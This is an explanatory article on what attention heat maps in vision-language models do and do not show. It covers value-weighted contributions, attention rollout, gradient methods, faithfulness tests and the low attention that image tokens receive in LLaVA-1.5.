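# What attention maps reveal about how vision-language models use images, and how anchor tokens complicate them

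## What is an attention map of a vision-language model taken to show?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph and ask what animal is lying on the sofa. Most such models combine a large language model, like those behind ordinary chatbots, with a component that turns images into a form the language model can process. Inside the language model, an operation called attention lets each word or piece of the image take in information from others, in proportions that the network computes for each input. An attention map displays some of these proportions as a heat map over the photograph, which is bright where a chosen word took a large share of information from that part of the image and dark where it took little.

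People commonly draw two conclusions from such maps. Either may be right in a given case, but neither follows from the map alone, because of how these models move information from one place to another. The first is that the model answered "cat" because of the region around the cat, since that region received a lot of attention. The second, drawn when the image receives hardly any attention, is that the model ignored the photograph and answered from its general knowledge of language.

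### How an image becomes tokens

Much of the research on this question uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from a vision encoder (CLIP-ViT-L-336px), a language model (Vicuna) and a small two-layer network that connects them (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into square patches. *Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies the encoder as ViT-L/14, which means each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the image becomes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576, patches. The encoder produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch, and the connecting network converts it to the length that the language model uses for words. These 576 converted vectors are the image tokens. Each one stands for a patch but may also contain information from elsewhere in the image, because the encoder has its own attention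 layers.

Text takes fewer steps than an image to turn into vectors. A tokenizer splits it into words and word fragments, and the model looks up a stored vector for each. The image and text vectors then form a single sequence. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides this sequence into four parts: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the image, the user's instruction, and the answer so far. In the paper's sample of 1,000 image-text pairs, image tokens made up 64 per cent of the input on average.

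Newer models keep the three-part design but change the image resolution and the number of tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that accepts images at their native resolution and merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. Under the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels is divided into a 56-by-56 grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches, and merging them in groups of four gives 784 tokens. Some recent models also add image features to the language model at several layers, not only at the input, a design that *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines in nine released models.

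### The attention formula

The language model in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Each token position has a vector that starts as the token's input vector, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) built their method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* on this fact. Any effect the image tokens have on the answer must pass through attention, which is a good reason to look at attention.

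Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. In the scheme of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, a head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors. The query describes, loosely, what a position is looking for; the key describes what a position has on offer; the value is the material that the head will actually pass on. (Many papers also call the words of the user's question "query tokens". The two uses have nothing to do with each other.) For a receiving token *i* and a source token *j*, a head in a language model computes

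$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad \text{output}_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

where *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key, and *W<sub>O</sub>* is a learned matrix that brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. The number α<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that one token gives out in one head add up to 1.

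Attention weights sum to 1, so a token can get a small weight simply because another token scored high. Suppose a token attends to three sources with scores of 2, 1 and 0 before exponentiation. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises from 0 to 3, the first source's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.24, even though its own score hasn't changed. The formula also multiplies each weight by a value vector, which a heat map of the weights doesn't show.

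### The causal mask, and reading versus answering

The sums in the formula run only over positions up to *i*. Language models enforce this with a causal mask. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) represents the mask as a table added to the scores, with zero for a token's own and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero weight.

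Because the image usually comes before the question, the mask restricts where image information can go. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) lists the permitted directions: from image to question, from image to answer, and from question to answer. Since nothing flows from the question back to the image, the vectors at the image positions in LLaVA-1.5 are identical whether the user asks about the cat or the wallpaper, and any selection of what matters for the question has to happen at later tokens. The mask also applies among the patches. They enter row by row from the top left (*From Drop-off to Recovery*, 2026), so the first patch can draw on no other patch and the last can draw on all 575 others.

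Some models relax this rule. Google's Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions but not to a question that follows them, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). PaliGemma drops the mask for the whole input, both image and prompt, so the question can affect the image tokens.

The model works in two phases. In the first, often called prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one pass and computes every layer at every prompt position. The output vector at the last prompt position gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer. In the second phase, the model picks a token, appends it, computes the layers for that new position only, and repeats. Kaduri and colleagues stress that the internal vectors of the image and question tokens do not change after the first pass.

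Question tokens can take up image information while the model reads the prompt, and answer tokens can do so later, while the model writes. A map drawn for an answer token covers only the writing stage. It is also easy to pick a map one position too late. The model computes the attention weights at the word "cat" in the answer after it has chosen "cat", in order to choose what comes next. The weights behind the choice of "cat" are one position earlier, which for a one-word answer is the last token of the prompt.

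### From weights to a heat map

To draw a map for LLaVA-1.5, one takes the weights that a single token gives out in a single head, keeps the 576 that go to image tokens, arranges them in a 24-by-24 grid and stretches the grid over the photograph. The 7-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), so an answer of 20 tokens comes with more than 20,000 such maps. Nobody looks at them all. The usual way out is an average,

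$$M_j=\frac{1}{|Q|\,|S|}\sum_{i\in Q}\;\sum_{(\ell,h)\in S}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

where *Q* is the set of receiving tokens and *S* the set of heads *h* in layers ℓ that the researcher has decided to include.

Papers differ widely in which layers and heads they use. Kaduri and colleagues average over all heads and all generated tokens and draw one map per layer. *AnswerMap* (2026), which uses attention as a baseline for a different kind of map, tries the last layer, the single layer that did best in a sweep on 200 examples, and rollout, which chains the weights of successive layers together. In *WISH* (2026), Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues object to including every head regardless of how much it matters for the word in question. They estimate how far the word's score would fall if each head could not attend to the image, and keep the highest-ranked heads, 71 of 1,024 in their example for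 the word "sheep". They then plot how sensitive the word's score is to each attention weight, rather than the weights themselves.

Averaging across heads can hide one head's strong attention to a patch. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and one gives a patch on the cat a weight of 0.60 while the others give it 0.01 each. The average is 0.028, so the patch will look slightly dimmer than a patch of wallpaper to which every head gives 0.03.

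Which heads attend most to an object also depends on the token from which attention is measured. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they sent to the image region that a question concerned, measuring from the last prompt token, the question tokens, or the answer tokens. Rankings made from different tokens shared a median of only 49 of their top 100 heads, whereas rankings made from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99.

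Programs that draw attention maps commonly rescale the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1 on the colour scale, as Wahba and colleagues do. This makes the pattern visible but removes the total amount of attention on the image. A token that gives the image 60 per cent of its attention and one that gives it 0.6 per cent produce the same map if they spread that attention in the same way. Showing that a model gave little attention to the image therefore requires the sum of the weights over all image tokens, which can't be read from a rescaled map.

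A map also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot draw one for a commercial model that they reach only through its interface. In some newer designs, even people with full access can map only some of the layers. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B has full attention in just six of its 24 layers. The other 18 use linear attention, a variant that takes less compute and produces no softmax weights to plot.

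### What people use the maps for

The most familiar use of an attention map is explanation, where a user or developer checks whether the bright region is the one the question was about. Cropping methods cut out the map's highest-scoring region and feed it back to the model as a closer view. *AnswerMap* does this with a map built from the model's yes/no answers about strips of the image instead of from attention. To save computation, Chen and colleagues rank image tokens by the attention they receive and discard the lowest-ranked, for instance the bottom half after the second layer. To reduce hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture, *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shifts attention from image tokens that seem irrelevant to the rest of the image.

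### Three claims that need different evidence

These uses rest on claims of different strength, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim is about where attention went. The map is enough to establish this claim if its caption states which tokens, layers and heads were used. An example is "In layer 14, averaged over heads, the last prompt token's largest attention weights were on patches showing the cat", which only reports a measurement.

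A claim about which tokens changed the answer is causal. It means that the answer or its probability would have been different if those tokens had held something else or if later tokens had been unable to attend to them. Kadir and Sonntag state that where a head attends is only a correlation, and that showing the model uses the head requires an intervention. A token can receive a large attention weight and still pass on very little, as attention sinks do.

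Whether the model used the image at all is also a separate question, which researchers can often test without examining the model's internals. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B with and without the visual input. On natural photographs, it named the object correctly 97.9 per cent of the time with the image and 9.6 per cent without it. For the position of one object relative to another, it was correct 85.1 per cent of the time with the image and 26.4 per cent without it. The model clearly used the images in these tasks, whatever its attention maps look like. However, the test measures accuracy over a set of questions, so it can't show whether the model used the image for a single answer that it could also have guessed.

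The image can affect the answer even when attention to it is negligible. If the question tokens picked up the relevant facts from the image while the model read the prompt, the answer token can get those facts from them and give the image tokens almost no weight. The image can also matter without any single region being necessary. For example, a model shown a photograph of two dogs may still answer "dog" when either one is blanked out. Some readers also treat a sharply focused map as a sign that the answer is correct, which is a separate claim about reliability. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) call this the Attention-Confidence Assumption in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*.

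Researchers test the causal claims mainly with two interventions. Geva and colleagues introduced one of them, attention knockout, which sets selected scores to minus infinity so that certain tokens cannot attend to certain others, and then measures how much worse the prediction gets. The remaining weights grow because the weights must still sum to 1. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, blocking the first source raises the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27.

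Causal patching, also called activation patching, copies internal vectors from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If vectors copied from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run move the answer from Rome towards Paris, they carried information about the landmark. For vision-language models, Salazar and colleagues keep the question the same and change the image, for instance by mirroring it so that left becomes right. They rely mainly on patching because a model that loses one route for image information may switch to another that it does not normally use.

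## Why can an attention weight misstate how much information moved?

An attention weight leaves out the value vector it multiplies. It also covers only a single step from one token to another, while image information may reach the answer through other tokens.

### Weight times value

In the attention formula, a head applies the matrix *W<sub>O</sub>* after it has added up the weighted values. These operations are linear, so one can just as well apply the matrix to each value vector first and add afterwards:

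$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,f_j,\qquad f_j=v_jW_O$$

Each term in this sum is the attention contribution of one source token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length (norm) of that term, which equals the weight times the length of the transformed value *f<sub>j</sub>*. Suppose a head at an answer token draws on three sources:

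| Source | Weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Patch showing the cat | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Another word | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The comma has sixteen times the attention weight of the patch but adds less than half as much to the head's output. A heat map of this head's attention weights would show the patch as nearly dark.

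Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a language model that reads a whole text without a causal mask, by running 992 Wikipedia passages through its 144 heads. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, and that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The effect was small because the separator's value vector tended to be short where its weight was large, which kept its contribution small. The rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. The near-zero correlation for ordinary words is a milder problem, but it still means that the weight is a poor guide to the value's length. In the head with the widest spread, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66.

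BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in a way that attention maps can't show. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed value vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

An attention weight can also understate how much information moved. *Focus Matters* (2026) compares the attention that low-attention tokens receive in vision encoders with their share of the value-side contribution, and reports that these tokens can have more influence than their weights suggest. Because the encoder produces the image tokens, some of this mismatch arises before the language model computes any attention weights.

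Contribution length has limits of its own, because vectors have directions. If one patch adds (0.10, 0) and another adds (−0.10, 0), both have a contribution of length 0.10 and together they add nothing. A second trouble arises when all the values have a large component in common. Write each transformed value as *c* + *d<sub>j</sub>*, with *c* the same for every token. The weights sum to 1, so the head outputs

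$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(c+d_j)=c+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}d_j$$

and *c* arrives in full wherever the attention goes. Only the *d<sub>j</sub>* differ between sources, but the lengths include *c* and can make every patch look important. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, allow for both problems. They subtract the average value of all image tokens from each image token's value (and do the same for text), and then measure how far the remainder points in the direction of the total update at the receiving token.

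### When one weight goes, the others grow

When attention knockout blocks a token that held a weight of 0.80, the remaining weights keep their proportions and each of them grows fivefold. In general, removing source *r* turns every other weight into

$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ir}}$$

In the example, blocking the comma raises the patch's attention weight from 0.05 to 0.25 and the other word's from 0.15 to 0.75. Their contributions grow from 0.10 to 0.50 and from 0.06 to 0.30. The comma contributed only 0.04, but blocking it changes the head's output by far more than that. A token with a value vector near zero can therefore have a large effect on the output, because its weight reduces the contributions of all the other tokens.

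Attention knockout removes the comma's contribution but also amplifies the contributions of the other tokens, so a large effect does not prove that the comma passed on information. A test of that would keep the comma's weight at 0.80 and replace its value vector with zeros. This would remove only the comma's contribution of 0.04 and leave the patch's at 0.10. Setting the comma's weight to zero without rescaling the others gives the same result for this head, but the weights then no longer sum to 1, which never happened during training.

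A low total for the image can also mislead, because the patch's weight of 0.05 is a quarter of the attention that didn't go to the comma.

### What an average over heads leaves out

Averaging over heads can hide one head's strong attention, as in the earlier example of the patch on the cat. It also ignores that each head transforms values with its own matrices. Suppose one head gives patch A a weight of 0.40 and patch B a weight of 0, and a second head does the reverse. Both patches average 0.20, so they look equally bright. But if the transformed values have length 0.1 in the first head and 2 in the second, patch A contributes 0.04 and patch B contributes 0.80, which is twenty times as much.

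High attention weights are a poor guide to which heads should be included in the average. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites two studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the ones the task depended on. Voita and colleagues switched heads off and found that heads with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while some heads with lower average attention were essential for handling rare words.

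### A two-layer example

Contributions, unlike weights, describe correctly what one head adds in one layer. But they too describe a single step.

Suppose a sequence has one image token, one question token and one answer position. In the first layer, the question token gives the image a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4, while the answer position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer position gives the image 0, the question token 0.8 and itself 0.2. The answer position's attention map is black over the image in both layers, but image information still reaches it through the question token. Multiplying the weights along that path gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so by this calculation 48 per cent of the answer position's second-layer input comes from the image.

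The figure of 0.48 ignores the residual stream, in which the question token keeps its earlier content along with whatever it takes in. If the attention output and the earlier vector each contribute half of each layer's result, the two weights become 0.4 and 0.3, and their product is 0.12, while the direct weight is still 0.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this calculation into a method for any number of layers and called it attention rollout. They average the weights over heads in each layer, mix the resulting table *W* half and half with the identity matrix *I* (which stands for the residual path), and multiply the tables from the first layer to the last:

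$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_\ell=A_\ell\,\tilde A_{\ell-1},\qquad \tilde A_1=A_1$$

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) explain in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that the multiplication takes every path from an input token to the final position, multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. In the example, the answer position gets 0.12 from the image, 0.28 from the question and 0.60 from itself.

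Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass from one end to the other. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, which here is 0.3. The same two layers therefore yield 0, 0.12, 0.3 or 0.48, depending on the convention. Any of the last three is a better indication than 0 of whether information from the image could have reached the answer, but none of them measures how much information moved.

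To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these effects with each method's ranking of the words. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the third layer, raw attention's correlation was −0.11. Rollout and flow had almost no advantage on a second model, a compressed BERT trained to classify sentiment. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the rankings with gradients instead, and all three methods had correlations between 0.09 and 0.14 in the last layer.

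### Where rollout goes wrong

Rollout treats image information like dye in water: once some of it is in the question token, anything that draws on the question token gets a proportional amount. Real heads select. If one writes out the path in the two-layer example and leaves aside normalisation and the feed-forward parts, the image vector *x* reaches the answer as

$$0.8\times0.6\times x\,W_V^{(1)}W_O^{(1)}W_V^{(2)}W_O^{(2)}$$

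Rollout keeps the 0.48 but leaves out the matrices. The first head might write the cat's colour into the question token, while the second head's value matrix picks up only grammatical number. The product of the matrices would then be close to zero for colour, so almost no colour information would arrive, but the rollout score would not change. Rollout can also underestimate how much information moved when a small weight multiplies a large value at each step.

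The feed-forward layers make this harder still because they can transform, amplify or erase the information a token has collected, though they don't move information between tokens. Rollout ignores these changes.

The half-and-half rule, which gives attention and the residual path equal weight, is another assumption with large effects. In a 32-layer model such as LLaVA-1.5, it implies that the residual path alone preserves 0.5³² of a token's original vector, about two parts in ten billion. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to the equal weighting and estimate the balance in each layer from the vectors and their gradients.

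The causal mask in vision-language models adds a problem that Abnar and Zuidema warned of, though their own models had no such mask. With a mask, early tokens can send information to every later token, and rollout drifts towards them even when attention favours no token. If three tokens always spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can attend to, and we leave out the residual path, then after two layers rollout attributes 0.61 of the third token's content to the first token, 0.28 to the second and 0.11 to the third. The system prompt and the image come first in most vision-language prompts, so rollout gives them more weight because of their position alone. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to before using rollout on such models.

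*Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adapts rollout to current designs and uses the maps to outline objects in video. It replaces the plain average over heads with one that gives more weight to heads with stronger peak attention to the visual tokens. This reduces the noise from heads that hardly attend to the picture. But the weighting still depends on attention weights, so a head that puts most of its attention on one uninformative image token would score well.

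### Is attention an explanation?

Doubts about attention weights began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether the weights give a faithful explanation, one that reflects why the model made its prediction. An explanation can make sense to a person, and so be plausible, without being faithful. For example, a heat map that highlights "waste" in a film review is plausible whether or not the word affected the prediction.

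Most of Jain and Wallace's models read a text forwards and backwards with a recurrent network, which updates a running vector word by word, and then averaged the resulting vectors with a single attention layer. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input) and the effect of leaving the word out. Agreement was weak. On film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that treats each word separately.

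Next they kept everything else in the trained model fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. For one negative review, the median change in output was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For the same review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", and the output was 0.01 with both. However, changing the weights did change the output for hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, presumably because a few words in such notes are decisive.

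Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that the weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of what earlier layers did to the words. They set weights to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.

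Serrano and Smith then removed items in order, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision flipped. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. When the encoder was a recurrent network, decisions survived the removal of a surprisingly large part of the text. Decisions flipped much sooner in models with no encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith infer that the recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few words over the vectors of many others, so a weight on a position is no longer equivalent to a weight on the word there.

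Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but criticized the experiment that substituted new weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom because a 179-word review has 179 weights to adjust and the output is a single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

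"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether a model needs its learned attention weights by replacing them with uniform ones. This barely hurt the model on two news datasets (on one, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960). Learned attention made little difference there, so those datasets could not show whether it explains the model's predictions. On the diabetes notes, the score dropped from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test gave fixed weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's weights. The original model's trained weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

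Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, such a model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had obtained one text at a time. When they gave these alternative weights to the simpler network, its score fell to 0.503 on the diabetes notes and from 0.905 to 0.700 on film reviews. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the network did just as well with the alternative weights as with the originals.

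The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Learned weights often contain real information about which words matter, but a model can often reach the same prediction with different weights. The weights can therefore offer a plausible pointer to relevant words, but as Wiegreffe and Pinter say, it takes more evidence to claim that the model answered as it did because of those words.

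It is less clear how far this carries over to vision-language models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, whose results depend on the models used. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested and notes that the evidence comes largely from encoder models used for classification. The shuffling results come from networks with a single attention layer that classify texts or answer questions about them, and a language model with 1,024 heads in 32 layers may respond to shuffling quite differently. Serrano and Smith's point about mixing applies more strongly to vision-language models, because a vision encoder mixes the patches before the language model starts, and every layer of the language model mixes the tokens again.

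### Adding the gradient

One response to the dispute was to combine weights with gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, did so for models that take both images and text. For each weight in each head, they compute how much the score of the chosen answer would rise if that weight increased slightly. They multiply this gradient by the weight, set negative results to zero and only then average over heads:

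$$\bar A=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h)}}\odot A^{(h)}\right)^{+}$$

Here *y* is the score of the answer, *H* is the number of heads, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the raised plus sign keeps only positive values. In models where image and text share one sequence, a relevance matrix *R* starts as the identity, and each layer updates it by *R* ← *R* + *ĀR*. The method therefore follows indirect paths, as rollout does.

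The gradient brings back the value vector that the raw weight leaves out. Let *g* be the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output at the receiving token. Because the output is a weighted sum of the *f<sub>j</sub>*,

$$\alpha_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=g\cdot(\alpha_{ij}f_j)$$

The product is the token's attention contribution, measured along the direction that raises the score. Suppose two patches each contribute a vector of length 0.10, one pointing along *g* and one directly against it, and *g* has length 3. The first gets +0.30 and the second gets −0.30, which the method sets to zero. Raw weights and contribution lengths don't capture this difference. Neither does rollout, which produces the same map for the answer "cat" as for "dog". However, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change in one weight while the others stay fixed, and under softmax,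 changing one weight always changes the others.

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 visual questions with LXMERT and VisualBERT, two image-text models that pick an answer from a fixed list. They deleted image tokens step by step, starting with those their method ranked lowest, and tracked accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80 per cent of the image tokens. The gap between rollout and their method varied a lot between model designs. In a plain image classifier, rollout came close to their method (53.1 against 54.6 on the test that removes the least relevant patches first). In an object detector, where they turned the maps into outlines of objects, rollout scored 0.1 for average precision, raw attention 5.6 and their method 13.1.

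Their earlier method, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), combined gradients with relevance scores passed backwards through every component of the network. Plain gradient weighting is much simpler and did about as well, which helps explain its popularity. *WISH*, which maps how sensitive a word's score is to each weight, belongs to the same family.

Models that write free text have a different gradient for every word they produce, so a method must also choose which words to include. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) computes the gradient for selected words of the answer. Shen's *GLIMPSE* (2025) covers the whole response and weights each layer by its gradient and by a factor that grows with depth, based on the assumption that deeper layers hold more meaning. If the question tokens take in image information in early layers, this factor gives those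 layers less weight, though Shen notes that a strong gradient can override it.

### Does the brightest region support the answer?

Weights and lengths cannot be negative, so they cannot show when a region lowers the probability of the model's answer, as when a second animal in the photograph makes "cat" less certain. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked how often this happens with the region that an explanation ranks highest. They removed that region and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. They counted a violation if the explanation presented the region as support but confidence rose without it.

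On VQA 2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs, raw attention failed in 40 per cent of cases. Picking regions at random would fail in about 50 per cent if the effects of removal went up and down equally often. Attention multiplied by its gradient failed in only 6 per cent. The sign of the gradient accounted for only part of this improvement, since weights combined with the sign alone failed in 27 per cent of cases, and weights combined with the size alone failed in 25 per cent. Weighting by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues propose, failed in about 40 per cent of cases on two of the four image-question models. Contribution lengths may still measure how much a token adds, but these results show that they can't be read as support for a particular answer.

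Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a region because a picture with a hole in it is unusual input and may disturb the model regardless of what the region contained. Their test also covers only the top-ranked region of the map. The image-question models were small classifiers, and most of them received regions around detected objects instead of a grid of patches, so we can't assume the 40 per cent figure holds for today's models.

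### Values and indirect paths together

Yuan and colleagues combine the two repairs, for values and for indirect steps, and apply them to current models, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. Their method, VTRACE, first gives every pair of tokens a direct score *W*, built from the weights and the centred values described above and averaged over layers. It then adds up all paths between two tokens, including those that run through words the model has written on the way to its answer:

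$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I$$

The number γ sets how much the longer paths count, and *W* is rescaled so that its largest entry is about 1. The series is finite because the tokens are causally ordered.

In one of their examples, a police officer's cap supports the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st when only the strongest path is counted, and 2nd when all paths are added together. Many weak paths can together outweigh a strong one. For example, twenty paths of 0.01 add up to 0.20, four times as much as a single path of 0.05.

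The cap is a hand-picked example, and it looks like a success partly because a person would expect the cap to matter. Deletion tests over whole benchmarks are better evidence. Yuan and colleagues restored image tokens in ranked order and measured how quickly the original response became likely again. The score fell from 0.631 to 0.578 without the indirect paths, but only to 0.625 without the centring of values. Rollout, which does not use values, was weaker than VTRACE on all six benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it still ranked second of eight methods when tokens were restored, though not when they were removed.

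Unlike rollout, VTRACE averages over layers before chaining the steps together, so it can count routes that the model cannot take. If a question token picks up information about the cap in layer 20, another token cannot read it from there in layer 3, but VTRACE's sum still includes that path.

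## Why do image tokens get so little attention, and could anchor tokens explain it?

The question comes largely from *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, in which Chen and colleagues measured where LLaVA-1.5 directs its attention while it writes an answer. In most layers, image tokens received a tiny share of the attention, although they made up most of the input. They proposed that a few other tokens, which they called anchors, had already collected what the model needed from the image. This explanation fits the measurement poorly, because most of the attention goes to tokens that can't contain anything about the image.

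### The measurement

Chen and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 their 1,000 image-text pairs, which came from four kinds of task: captions, everyday questions about photographs, exam-style questions with figures, and choosing an action from a picture of a scene. As the model wrote each response, they recorded the attention weights that every new token gave to the system prompt, the image, the user's instruction and the answer so far. They then computed two quantities for each kind of token *T*. Written as averages over the *n* tokens of a response, these are

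$$\lambda_T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{ij},\qquad \epsilon_T=\frac{\lambda_T}{|T|}$$

The first, attention allocation, is the total share of attention that goes to tokens of that kind. The second, attention efficiency, is that total divided by the number of such tokens, which gives the average share per token. (The paper sums over the response instead of averaging, which doesn't affect the ratios.) Both are averages over all heads and examples.

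In the study, the first two layers are shallow and the other 30 are deep. In the deep layers, the system prompt took 85 per cent of the attention, and an average image token received only 0.21 per cent (1/472) as much as an average system-prompt token. In the shallow layers, it received 50 per cent as much.

*LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention to image tokens also falls with depth in four models of the LLaVA family, with more than 80 per cent of deep-layer attention going to what the paper calls instruction tokens. These include the system prompt as well as the user's question.

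### Per token and in total

A ratio of 472 to 1 makes it sound as if the model hardly attended to the image at all. But there are 576 image tokens, and the ratio compares only one of them with one token of the system prompt. If the system prompt has *S* tokens, the image's total share in the deep layers is

$$576\times\frac{0.85}{472\,S}\approx\frac{1.04}{S}$$

which is about 5 per cent for a system prompt of 20 tokens and 1 per cent for one of 100. With 40 tokens, the figures would be as follows:

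| Deep layers | System prompt (40 tokens) | Image (576 tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token | 2.1% | 0.0045% | 472 to 1 |
| Total | 85% | 2.6% | 33 to 1 |

The image's total of 2.6 per cent of attention is still low. The image makes up 64 per cent of the input, so evenly spread attention would give it about 25 times as much. But 2.6 per cent is about a sixth of the attention that doesn't go to the system prompt. It is also an average over heads, so individual heads may attend to the image far more.

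In the first two layers, an average image token got half the attention of an average system-prompt token, so the image had lower attention efficiency. In total, though, 576 image tokens at half weight get about seven times as much attention as 40 system-prompt tokens at full weight. Chen and colleagues are right that image tokens have the lowest efficiency at every depth, but in these layers the image as a whole probably received far more attention than the system prompt did.

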